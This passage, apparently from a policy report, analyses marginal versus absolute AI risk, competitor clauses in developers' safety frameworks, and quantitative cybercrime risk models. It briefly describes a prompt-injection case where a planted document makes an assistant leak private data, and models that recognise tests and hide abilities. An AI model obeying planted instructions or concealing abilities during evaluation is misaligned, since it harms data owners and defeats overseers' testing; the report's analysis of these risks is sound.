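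Here R₀ is the initial risk. The risk is 63% higher after ten releases, 1.98 times its original level after fourteen, and 2.08 times after fifteen. Five developers that each released three models a year would double the risk in one year and raise it ninefold in three, without any of them breaking the rule.

A developer could also get around the rule by taking smaller steps. A model that would raise the risk by 20% fails. But if the developer releases three intermediate models first, each of the four releases raises the risk by about 4.7% and passes.

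If the regulator instead required every model to keep the total within 5% of the original level, the second release would fail, because two 5% increases raise the total by 10.25% (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025). Both rules allow a 5% increase, but they measure it from different baselines.

Small steps are also hard to measure, which weakens the first argument for marginal risk. Suppose that 20% of attempts at a simulated cyberattack succeed with 2023 tools, and that each release raises the success rate by 5% of its current value. The first release would raise it to 21%, and testers would need more than 25,000 attempts with each set of tools to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. After fifteen releases the success rate would be about 42%, and about 70 attempts with each set would be enough to distinguish it from 20%. Marginal risk is therefore much harder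 to measure against a recent baseline than against a distant one. A developer that ran a few hundred attempts for every release could compare each release with the previous one and truthfully report fifteen times that it had found no significant increase.

The example gives the most that such a rule would permit. It isn't a prediction, because some releases reduce risk, some replace older models, and defences improve. Chen and Alaga's argument is about what the frameworks allow, not how far total risk has already risen.

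### What developers' frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. This is an unusual way to set a safety standard. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Their closest parallel is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already hold the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict supervision.

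Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

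Anthropic can still point to competitors to justify going ahead, but it must meet more conditions than before. For each threat, it must report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge a significant risk even when its own share of that risk is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal comparison, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

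These conditions make the argument visible, but it is still partly circular. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that allows for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A competitor can count Anthropic's models among those systems, so every developer can treat the risks from all the others as fixed.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a section on marginal risk. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to remain more protective is weak by itself, because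 if a competitor blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 99% to 51% and still meet it. How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on its judgement about overall risk.

This clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level.

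Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made adoption of its protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that statement in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause about security against theft of model weights. Under that clause, the company may adjust its recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

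Comparing a model's security risk with that of open models is the easiest competitor comparison to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a similar one is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models permits this comparison for security, but find it less clear whether the code permits it for safeguards against harmful use.

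Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the framework as requiring Meta to stop developing such a model if mitigation is impossible. The requirement is strict, but the definition makes it easy to avoid. If two companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through an attack, the terrorist could use either model if the other didn't exist, so neither is critical under a literal reading.

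Microsoft and Amazon use weaker baselines. Both consider how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, and Microsoft specifically includes open-weight models among those tools.

Developers of open-weight models face a version of the same choice. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. But the best closed models keep improving, so abilities that would have required intensive testing two years ago may qualify for lighter measures today. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across releases, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

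### What a developer would need to know

Before lowering a safeguard because of a competitor, a developer would have to make three judgements, according to Williams and colleagues.

It must decide whether the competitor's model is really as dangerous as it appears. Developers find this hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have only published test results and press releases, which can exaggerate what the model does. (Some companies have tested each other's models, which helps.)

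The company must then decide whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show up in a model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's well.

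Finally, it must decide whether the total risk would stay about the same. This requires a definition of a "meaningful" increase, which the frameworks don't provide.

If a developer had an independent 80% chance of getting each judgement right, it would get all three right only about half the time. Its errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to believe that its competitor is careless.

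### When weaker safeguards leave the total unchanged

Whether the total stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For **misuse**, the argument is that criminals will simply go to the least protected model, so safeguards elsewhere achieve nothing. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this to be true when the models are equally capable:

- Awareness. Criminals know that the less protected model exists and can help them.
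- Low switching costs. They can move to it easily. This may fail if the other model is open and needs expensive hardware or technical skill to run.
- No complementarity. Two poorly protected models are no more useful together than one.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since people can combine models with different strengths. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 30 know about the unprotected model and can run it. The other 70 try a famous chatbot and give up when it refuses. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because "the capability is already available", the number of people who get help rises from 30 to 100.

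**Accidents** are harms that nobody intends, such as bad medical advice, and they mostly increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a small company's poorly protected model has 5 million users and a large company's well-protected model has 100 million. Each week, the small company's model seriously harms one user in a million (5 cases), and the large company's model harms one in ten million (10 cases). If the large company relaxes its safeguards to the small company's level, the weekly total rises from 15 cases to 105. The argument about criminals switching doesn't apply here, because the small company's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm to the large company's users.

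**Autonomy risks** come from a model acting outside human control. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could double that chance. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%, which is almost double. If both models would fail for the same reason, the second adds much less. But escaped models could exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse, which could make the combined risk more than double.

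The marginal calculation gives its strangest results when the risk is very high. Suppose three companies each run a project with an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. Two of the projects together make it 96% likely, and the third raises this to 99.2%. Each company can truthfully claim that it adds only about three percentage points, even though the risk would disappear if all three stopped.

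Some courts have already dealt with this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. They don't offer a full legal analysis, but Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer who recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor could be in a similar position.

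Competitor clauses could also make things worse even when nobody makes a mistake. One careless company can lower the standard quickly if all the others are free to follow it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if developers take into account the models they expect competitors to release, they may behave recklessly because they predict that others will, making the prediction come true.

### Which baseline should a regulator ask for?

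**A fixed early baseline** prevents the drift, because the fifteenth release has the same baseline as the first. Anthropic already does something close to this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

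A fixed baseline becomes more artificial each year. Testers can keep copies of old models for comparison, but it will be increasingly hard to find test subjects who still work as people did in 2023. Defences also change, so an attack that would have succeeded against the software of 2023 may fail against software that its makers have since repaired with AI. A regulator could deal with this by keeping the attackers' tools at their 2023 level and updating the defences, but it would need to state that its baseline combines the two.

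Reporting risk against both baselines would take little extra work, and it follows from Chen and Alaga's recommendation that developers state which one they are using. The post-AI figure estimates how much risk the regulator would prevent by stopping this release, while the pre-AI figure serves as a warning of how far risk has moved from its pre-AI level.

They also add up differently. If R₀ is the original risk and Rₙ the risk after n releases, the post-AI figures add up to the whole increase:

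(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Comparing each new model with pre-AI figures can count the same harm more than once. If five similar models would each raise phishing losses from £100 million to £150 million on their own, the five estimates add up to £250 million of extra losses. The real increase might be £60 million, because a fraudster needs only one model.

In principle, a regulator could track total risk by adding up accurate post-AI figures. But if developers report zero whenever an increase is too small to detect, the sum will stay at zero even if the risk doubles. An occasional test against the fixed baseline would reveal the error.

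**"Globally at least as good"** (GAMAB, from its French initials) is a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the competitor clauses, it uses existing systems as the baseline, but it has the opposite effect, since a railway can't justify weakening its signalling system by citing the worst one in Europe.

Applied to AI, the rule would require safeguards to improve at least as fast as dangerous capabilities, which is more than most of the frameworks require. It has two gaps. First, total risk can rise even if every new model is as safe as the last, because a new model is often added to those already in use, whereas new signals usually replace old ones. Second, the rule accepts the starting level of risk, however high, so it doesn't settle how much total risk is acceptable.

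**A public body that tracks the total** could fill the first of these gaps. NTIA proposed a version of this for open-weight models. For each risk, the government would choose warning indicators, set a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. It would also monitor how long open models take to match the best closed ones, since that is roughly how long it would have to act before a capability could no longer be withdrawn. NTIA acknowledged that the US government didn't have the capacity to do this for many risks. The proposal is also open to risk creep, because it would have the government intervene when marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. To avoid this, the body would have to keep its thresholds fixed as the market changed.

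Such a body could also examine several developers' confidential safeguards and check a claim that a competitor is less careful. Without one, a regulator could still accept comparisons with competitors, but only as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic has committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. A developer that overestimates a competitor's safety wastes some money, but one that underestimates it may remove a protection that was working. This one-way rule would sometimes make a careful company pay for safeguards that achieve little, and it would not resolve Anthropic's worry about careful companies falling behind. But that worry is a better argument for imposing the same rule on every developer than for letting each one relax its safeguards when it judges that others have been careless enough.

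## How could a regulator estimate the total risk?

To estimate the total risk, a regulator would have to pick specific ways AI could hurt people, estimate the risk from each, and combine the estimates, because comparing each new model with a baseline doesn't show how large the total is. Engineers have long combined risk estimates this way for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. A few research groups are now trying it on general-purpose models, and the most detailed attempt so far concerns cybercrime, where much of the harm can be measured in money.

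### One scenario, four numbers

Suppose 100 criminal groups attack small firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until it pays. Each group makes two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. (All these figures are invented.) The expected damage is:

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

AI then helps criminals write malicious code and find weak targets. Twenty more groups take up ransomware, each group makes three attacks a year, and 7% of attacks succeed:

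120 × 3 × 0.07 × $1 million = $25.2 million a year

The absolute risk is now $25.2 million, and the marginal risk relative to a world without AI is $15.2 million. The number of groups grew by 20%, the attacks per group by 50% and the success rate by 40%, but together these changes increase the expected damage by 152%, because 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.52. A regulator who asked only whether AI makes each attack more likely to work would expect a 40% increase.

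The success rate is hard to observe, because victims and criminals rarely publicise failed attacks. Here is how the answer moves if the other three numbers stay the same:

| Success rate with AI | Expected damage per year | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $10.8 million | 1.1 times |
| 5% | $18.0 million | 1.8 times |
| 7% | $25.2 million | 2.5 times |
| 10% | $36.0 million | 3.6 times |
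| 14% | $50.4 million | 5.0 times |

With 360 attacks a year, each percentage point in the success rate adds $3.6 million in damage. Damage would exceed the old level even if AI made attacks less reliable, as long as more than 2.8% of them worked. If experts could only narrow the success rate to between 3% and 14%, the regulator's estimate would range from almost no change in damage to a fivefold increase. That estimate would be poor, but the regulator would know to measure the success rate next.

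### Building a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find such numbers for real scenarios. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but never measure the risk itself. They propose using risk models instead. A risk model sets out the steps from an AI system's abilities to a harm, with an estimate for each step. Their method for building a risk model has six stages.

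They started by choosing scenarios. For cybercrime, they listed attackers, targets and methods of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. They then favoured attacks with a track record, dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and looked for cases where AI would help attackers most.

Next they split each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. The number of groups and the number of attacks per group stay separate, because AI could tempt new people into crime as well as speed up those already in it. The success rate is the most complicated part, so it gets the finest split. In the ransomware example, an attacker might have to get into the firm's network (50% likely), run malicious code there (50%), spread to other machines (40%) and lock the files (50%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have worked, so the chance of completing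 the attack is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05

If AI raises only the chance of getting in, from 50% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 7%. Some steps can be done in more than one way. An attacker with a 30% chance of tricking an employee and a separate 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw can try both, for a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% chance of getting in.

Splitting the estimate into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge and to match with a test of an AI system. But a detailed list of steps will leave out routes that an expert might have included, without thinking about it, in one broad judgement. Two experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the steps, so the combined answer may describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

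The third stage is to estimate what the risk would be without AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports. A specialist then reviews every figure. Murray and colleagues tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. They sent the scenario to one of their reviewers, who objected to all three.

The researchers had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, but not which ones. For the step of running malicious code, they had replaced their real estimate of 50% with 85%. He called the range "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. In the ransomware example, a false 85% at that step would raise the damage from $10 million to $17 million, and his correction would lower it only to $12 million. The original 50% may also be wrong, since the researchers note that its source material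 is weak. They conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybercrime, but one forewarned reviewer and three numbers are limited evidence for that. A better test would use many reviewers who expected nothing unusual, and would also count their objections to the genuine figures, because a reviewer who disputed everything would catch every false value.

In the fourth stage, the researchers choose evidence about what AI systems can do. Trials with human participants and expert attempts to provoke bad behaviour would be the most informative, but they are expensive, and the results apply only to the AI model tested. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce. So the researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on a new AI model. They arrange the tasks from easiest to hardest and pick about five to mark increasing levels of ability.

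The fifth stage is expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' opinions into numbers. The researchers ask each expert questions such as: if this is the hardest task that an AI system can reliably solve, and a criminal group has full use of the system, how likely is the group to get its malicious code running? For each marker task, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer alone again. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who know both AI and crime.

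Finally, the researchers combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. Each run uses values from only one expert, so a pessimistic estimate of success rates is combined with the same expert's pessimistic estimate of the number of attackers.

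The ranges affect the average as well as the spread. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as damage, the researchers use a distribution with this mean:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Here m is the best guess, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose an expert thinks a ransomware attack most likely costs $1 million, but could cost as little as $200,000 or as much as $10 million. The mean is then about $2.4 million, and the estimate of annual damage without AI rises from $10 million to $23.7 million, even though the best guesses are the same.

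### What nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the method to build nine risk models. These cover attacks ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable states spying on other governments, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The researchers measured AI ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

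In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage compared with a world where attackers had little or no help from AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI system able to solve every task on both benchmarks would raise the damage much further. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, while in others it mostly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

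The expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because clumsy AI tools could slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. It was also partly an artifact of the method, because the estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those without it, which lowered the averages.

The ransomware example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the damage per attack without AI has the lopsided range above, which gives $23.7 million a year. With AI, the best guess is still $1 million, but the range is now symmetric, from $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the mean is $1 million and the yearly damage is $25.2 million. The estimated damage rises by only 6%, even though the attackers have become two and a half times as effective.

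Those narrow ranges came from a language model. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted were enough for only one of the nine risk models, on ransomware attacks against small firms. That risk model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different specialists, and one human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

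The human experts were not very consistent. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group should arguably be less certain and give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert estimated that AI would leave a factor at a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

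On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the two groups' predicted increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the results for the other eight scenarios may all be too low.

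Five simulated specialists also provide less information than five independent experts, because they all run on one model. If their errors were as correlated as those of the identical forecasters in the prediction-market study, the five would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent experts. Giving them different professional backgrounds may help somewhat, but they still agreed with each other more than the humans did. A regulator can mistake this close agreement for confidence.

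Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack to defend against first. That seems reasonable when the scenarios being compared have the same biases, but less so when the experts' ranges changed shape in only one of them.

### A broader, coarser method

Nine detailed scenarios cover only a small part of cybercrime. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give up some precision to cover more kinds of harm, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find the sequences of failures that could, for instance, melt a reactor core, and to estimate how likely each sequence is. These estimates are less precise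 for AI because a model has no parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, and because people can put it to uses that its developer never considered.

Assessors work through a long list of a system's features in four groups: its abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from dangerous things the system does competently as well as from mistakes in useful work. They also look at combinations of features, since a system that plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plans could be more dangerous than one that can't plan.

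Assessors then trace a path from the feature to the harm. In one of the researchers' examples, a company's AI assistant can store and search outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. Later, the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Assessors can also work backwards from the leak to find what made it possible.

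For regulators concerned with cumulative risk, the most relevant part is a list of ways harm can grow along such a path, including accrual over many uses and correlation between organisations that rely on similar models. A slightly biased diagnostic system, for example, could disadvantage the same group of patients at one hospital after another, and doctors might gradually adapt their practice to it. Murray's team, by contrast, doesn't claim to cover harms that spread slowly through society. The list doesn't quantify accrual, however, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured judgement for the social steps in a path.

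Assessors choose bands for severity and likelihood rather than exact figures. This avoids false precision, but the bands become very wide when combined. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an event this year between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the damage between $10 million and $100 million. The expected damage is then between $10,000 and $1 million, a hundredfold range. When team members disagree, they discuss their reasons and adopt the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against underestimating a single risk, but it would inflate a total. If each of four factors were 50% too high, their product would be about five times the correct value.

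The results go into a report card with separate figures for different kinds of risk, because Wisakanto and colleagues think a single overall score would hide the differences between risks and the ways they interact. When they published, the tool was an early spreadsheet in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet on whether two teams would give the same system similar scores. Testing this would be fairly inexpensive, and a regulator should probably do it before comparing developers' report cards.

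A regulator could use both methods, the broad one to decide which scenarios deserve attention and the detailed one for the few that seem to matter most.

### How good is the evidence?

Both methods depend on knowing what an AI system can do. A test shows only what the testers got the system to do, which Wisakanto and colleagues describe as a lower bound on its abilities. Someone with better prompts, better tools or more patience might get it to do more.

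Under-elicitation, where testers miss an ability that a model has, is especially harmful to an estimate of the total. Suppose there is a 20% chance that testers missed something that would double the success rate of attacks from 7% to 14%. The expected damage in the ransomware example rises from $25.2 million to $30.2 million, which is tolerable. But if a regulator has nine such scenarios based on the same tests, a missed ability makes all nine estimates too low, and the total is $454 million instead of $227 million. Adding scenarios doesn't average out this error. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of under-elicitation would outweigh every other factor if they included it. They left it out, so their results assume that the tests are accurate.

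Some systems may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, for example by hiding an ability. Wisakanto and colleagues report that testers find it increasingly hard to keep ahead of such models. This behaviour also undermines the statistics of repeated testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If the system recognised 9,000 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 were informative, and the bound should be 3 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Forecasts of rare failures from a small batch of queries have the same weakness.

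Even an accurate score may have little to do with harm. In 2025, the best AI systems that Murray and colleagues considered solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, which consists of contest puzzles, but only 12.5% of those on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. AI's skill therefore looks very different depending on the benchmark. The researchers matched each factor with whichever benchmark seemed more relevant, but neither tests the ability to deceive people. This is a serious gap, because the largest increase they found was in phishing, which relies largely on deception. They got that estimate by asking a language model how well a system that can solve hacking puzzles would write fraudulent emails. The increase may well be real, since AI plainly can write persuasive emails, but the benchmark provides almost no evidence for it.

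The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. These predictions are inconsistent with the instructions, which said that the first system could do everything the second could. Perhaps the harder task was less relevant to the crime, or the researchers had ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The human experts' estimates of total risk did rise steadily with difficulty, but these experts had seen all the tasks side by side, which may have encouraged that pattern.

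A more direct approach is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. Such studies are rare because they cost a lot and become outdated quickly. They also need many participants when success is uncommon. Researchers would need about 2,200 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories could organise that, and none could recruit foreign intelligence services as participants. Researchers can make success more common by studying a single step of an attack, but then they need a risk model to estimate how much that step contributes.

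An uplift study alone doesn't give a risk estimate either. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who asked what would follow if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. To estimate the chance of an epidemic, a regulator would also have to estimate how many people with that training would want to cause one, which no laboratory study can measure.

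A regulator has no historical rate to start from for events that have never happened. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on how common they are, but the limit is loose. Thirty years without a given kind of attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual chance above roughly 10%. If such an attack would kill a million people, the record is consistent with anything from zero to about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of that record also comes from before criminals had capable AI, which is the change the regulator wants to assess.

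The usual way of calculating marginal risk also fails here. A modeller who thinks AI makes attacks three times as common multiplies the current rate of attacks by three. But amateur hackers don't currently sabotage uranium-processing plants, so the current rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The modeller has to choose a new rate directly, with very little to base it on.

The estimate also misses any scenario that nobody listed. The choice of cyber scenarios and the data behind them are biased towards attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this for a twelve-month forecast because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total over that period. They also calculate the risk as if attacks could succeed only by the listed routes. Statisticians can add a "leak" term, a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route missing from the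 model. In the ransomware example, a 1% leak raises the success rate from 7% to 7.9% and the damage from $25.2 million to $28.5 million. The researchers left this term at zero for simplicity. Zero is almost certainly too low, though any other value would also have been a guess.

Some of the gaps can make the estimates too high. The cyber models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system, with no safeguards. If safeguards stopped half the groups in the ransomware example from using AI, the damage would be $17.6 million instead of $25.2 million. The models also leave out new defences, including those that use AI, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. A regulator therefore can't treat the results as a minimum or as a worst case.

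### Why adding up the scenarios doesn't give the total

Even with perfect estimates for nine scenarios, a regulator could not simply add them to get the total, because the crimes overlap. In one model by Murray and colleagues, a broker steals passwords from companies and sells them to other criminals. The theft causes little damage beyond the cost of cleaning up, so the researchers also included the cost of later ransomware attacks by the buyers.

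Suppose brokers who sell stolen passwords cause $2 million a year in cleanup costs, and their customers use the passwords to cause $10 million in ransomware damage. The brokers' model gives $12 million. A separate model of all ransomware gives $40 million, including the customers' $10 million. Adding the two results counts that $10 million twice, giving $52 million when the real damage is $42 million. The overlap may be smaller in the nine models, because their ransomware scenarios cover attackers who get in through software flaws, not stolen passwords. But crime statistics don't always record how an attacker got in, so a modeller who took the number of ransomware groups from general figures could easily count the same crimes in both models.

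The brokers' model also omits some damage, because buyers could use stolen passwords for espionage or fraud, and the researchers modeled only their use in ransomware attacks. So the same scenario can count some damage twice and omit other damage. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the models, so that the output of the brokers' model becomes an input to the others. Each loss would then appear once, in the model of the crime that directly caused it. But the regulator would need to know what fraction of stolen passwords goes to each kind of crime, and the sellers don't publish that information.

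Estimates for different crimes can also count the same criminals twice. If AI makes both phishing and ransomware more profitable, separate models of the two crimes may each predict 20 new groups. These could be the same 20 groups, which can't spend all their time on both crimes, so adding the two estimates could overstate the total risk.

The formula leaves out some costs and harms. In the ransomware example, failed attacks rise from 190 to about 335 a year. The formula assigns them no cost, though firms pay for the staff and software that stop them. The cyber models also count only money. The researchers acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths if they hit critical infrastructure, but they used dollars so that every scenario would have the same unit.

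Rare disasters are also easy to miss. Suppose one successful ransomware attack in a thousand spreads out of control and costs $1 billion, while the rest cost $1 million. The average cost per attack almost doubles, to $2 million, and the expected annual damage with AI rises from $25.2 million to about $50 million. But with 25 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen only about once in 40 years, so an expert relying on experience would probably never have seen one. Murray and colleagues say that their method is likely to underestimate such risks and recommend modelling them separately. The ranges in their results cover only the experts' uncertainty about the average year, so they don't show how bad the worst year could be.

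Another simplification is treating the factors as independent. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them. Suppose it is equally likely that AI helps criminals a little (60 groups and a 3% success rate) or a lot (180 groups and 11%). The averages are still 120 groups and 7%, and multiplying them still gives $25.2 million. But the true average over the two cases is $32.4 million, because there are more groups in the case where attacks succeed more often. Murray and colleagues did not model this link. Taking all the values in one run from the same expert captures part of it, but only to the extent that experts who expect more attackers also expect more success.

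The methodology paper does not estimate total risk. The researchers wanted to, but found that experts could give credible estimates only for narrow, detailed scenarios. A regulator with a larger budget could commission estimates for more scenarios, but there would also be more overlap between them.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Supporters of quantification mainly argue that using numbers helps people see what they disagree about. Two experts may both write that AI "significantly" increases the threat of ransomware, when one means by 20% and the other means tenfold. If they have to fill in the four numbers, they may discover that they disagree only about how many new groups will appear, and they can then look for evidence on that. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation also started with rough methods and refined them over decades, and supporters expect the same to happen with AI.

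Another advantage of numerical estimates is that they can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, the model needs revising. One of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also want to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. Neither check would be conclusive, because AI abilities and crime are both changing quickly. A rise in attacks might have another cause, and better defences might hide the effect of better attackers. But a prediction that fails badly would still be informative, and there are currently hardly any published predictions to check.

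A figure such as $25.2 million can give **false precision** because it looks like a measurement even when it is the product of four guesses. People tend to remember the figure and forget the assumptions. Publishing the range, and never the central figure alone, helps, but the range will be too narrow if it leaves out under-elicitation, missing scenarios and rare disasters. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they are sometimes too broad to be useful. If a developer's mitigation halves a risk, the risk may well stay in the same band, and the developer gets no credit.

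A regulator that refuses to use numbers is still guessing. When it approves a model because the model's dangerous abilities are below some threshold, it assumes that the risk at that threshold is tolerable, without writing down how large it thinks the risk is. This is a good reason to write the estimate down, but a weak reason to let the estimate settle the decision.

The objection about **harms to rights** is more fundamental, because better data would not remove it. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 1,000 people who apply to rent a flat, most of them from one ethnic group. An economist could estimate the cost of their longer search for a home, but that estimate would leave out the unequal treatment, which would be wrong even if they all found another flat the next day. Pricing the harm by lost income would also make it count for less when it happens to poor people. Privacy, free expression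 and fair trials raise similar problems.

The SaferAI researchers don't claim that their method works for bias, and an estimate of cybercrime losses can reasonably leave out discrimination as long as nobody presents it as the total risk. Wisakanto and colleagues' list of affected areas can include findings from separate assessments of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To include these findings in the report card, however, assessors must still place each one in a severity band, and so decide whether a loss of privacy for a million people is better or worse than a factory fire. That is still a moral judgement, although the bands make it less exact.

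A regulator may pay most attention to the harms that are easiest to quantify. Cybercrime would then get most of the staff and budget because its losses are easy to express in dollars, while the assessment would cover discrimination only briefly. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every estimate to list the harms it leaves out and name a person responsible for assessing each one. It could also treat some breaches of rights as unlawful regardless of the estimated financial damage, as courts already do.

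## How much total risk is acceptable, and how could a limit be shared?

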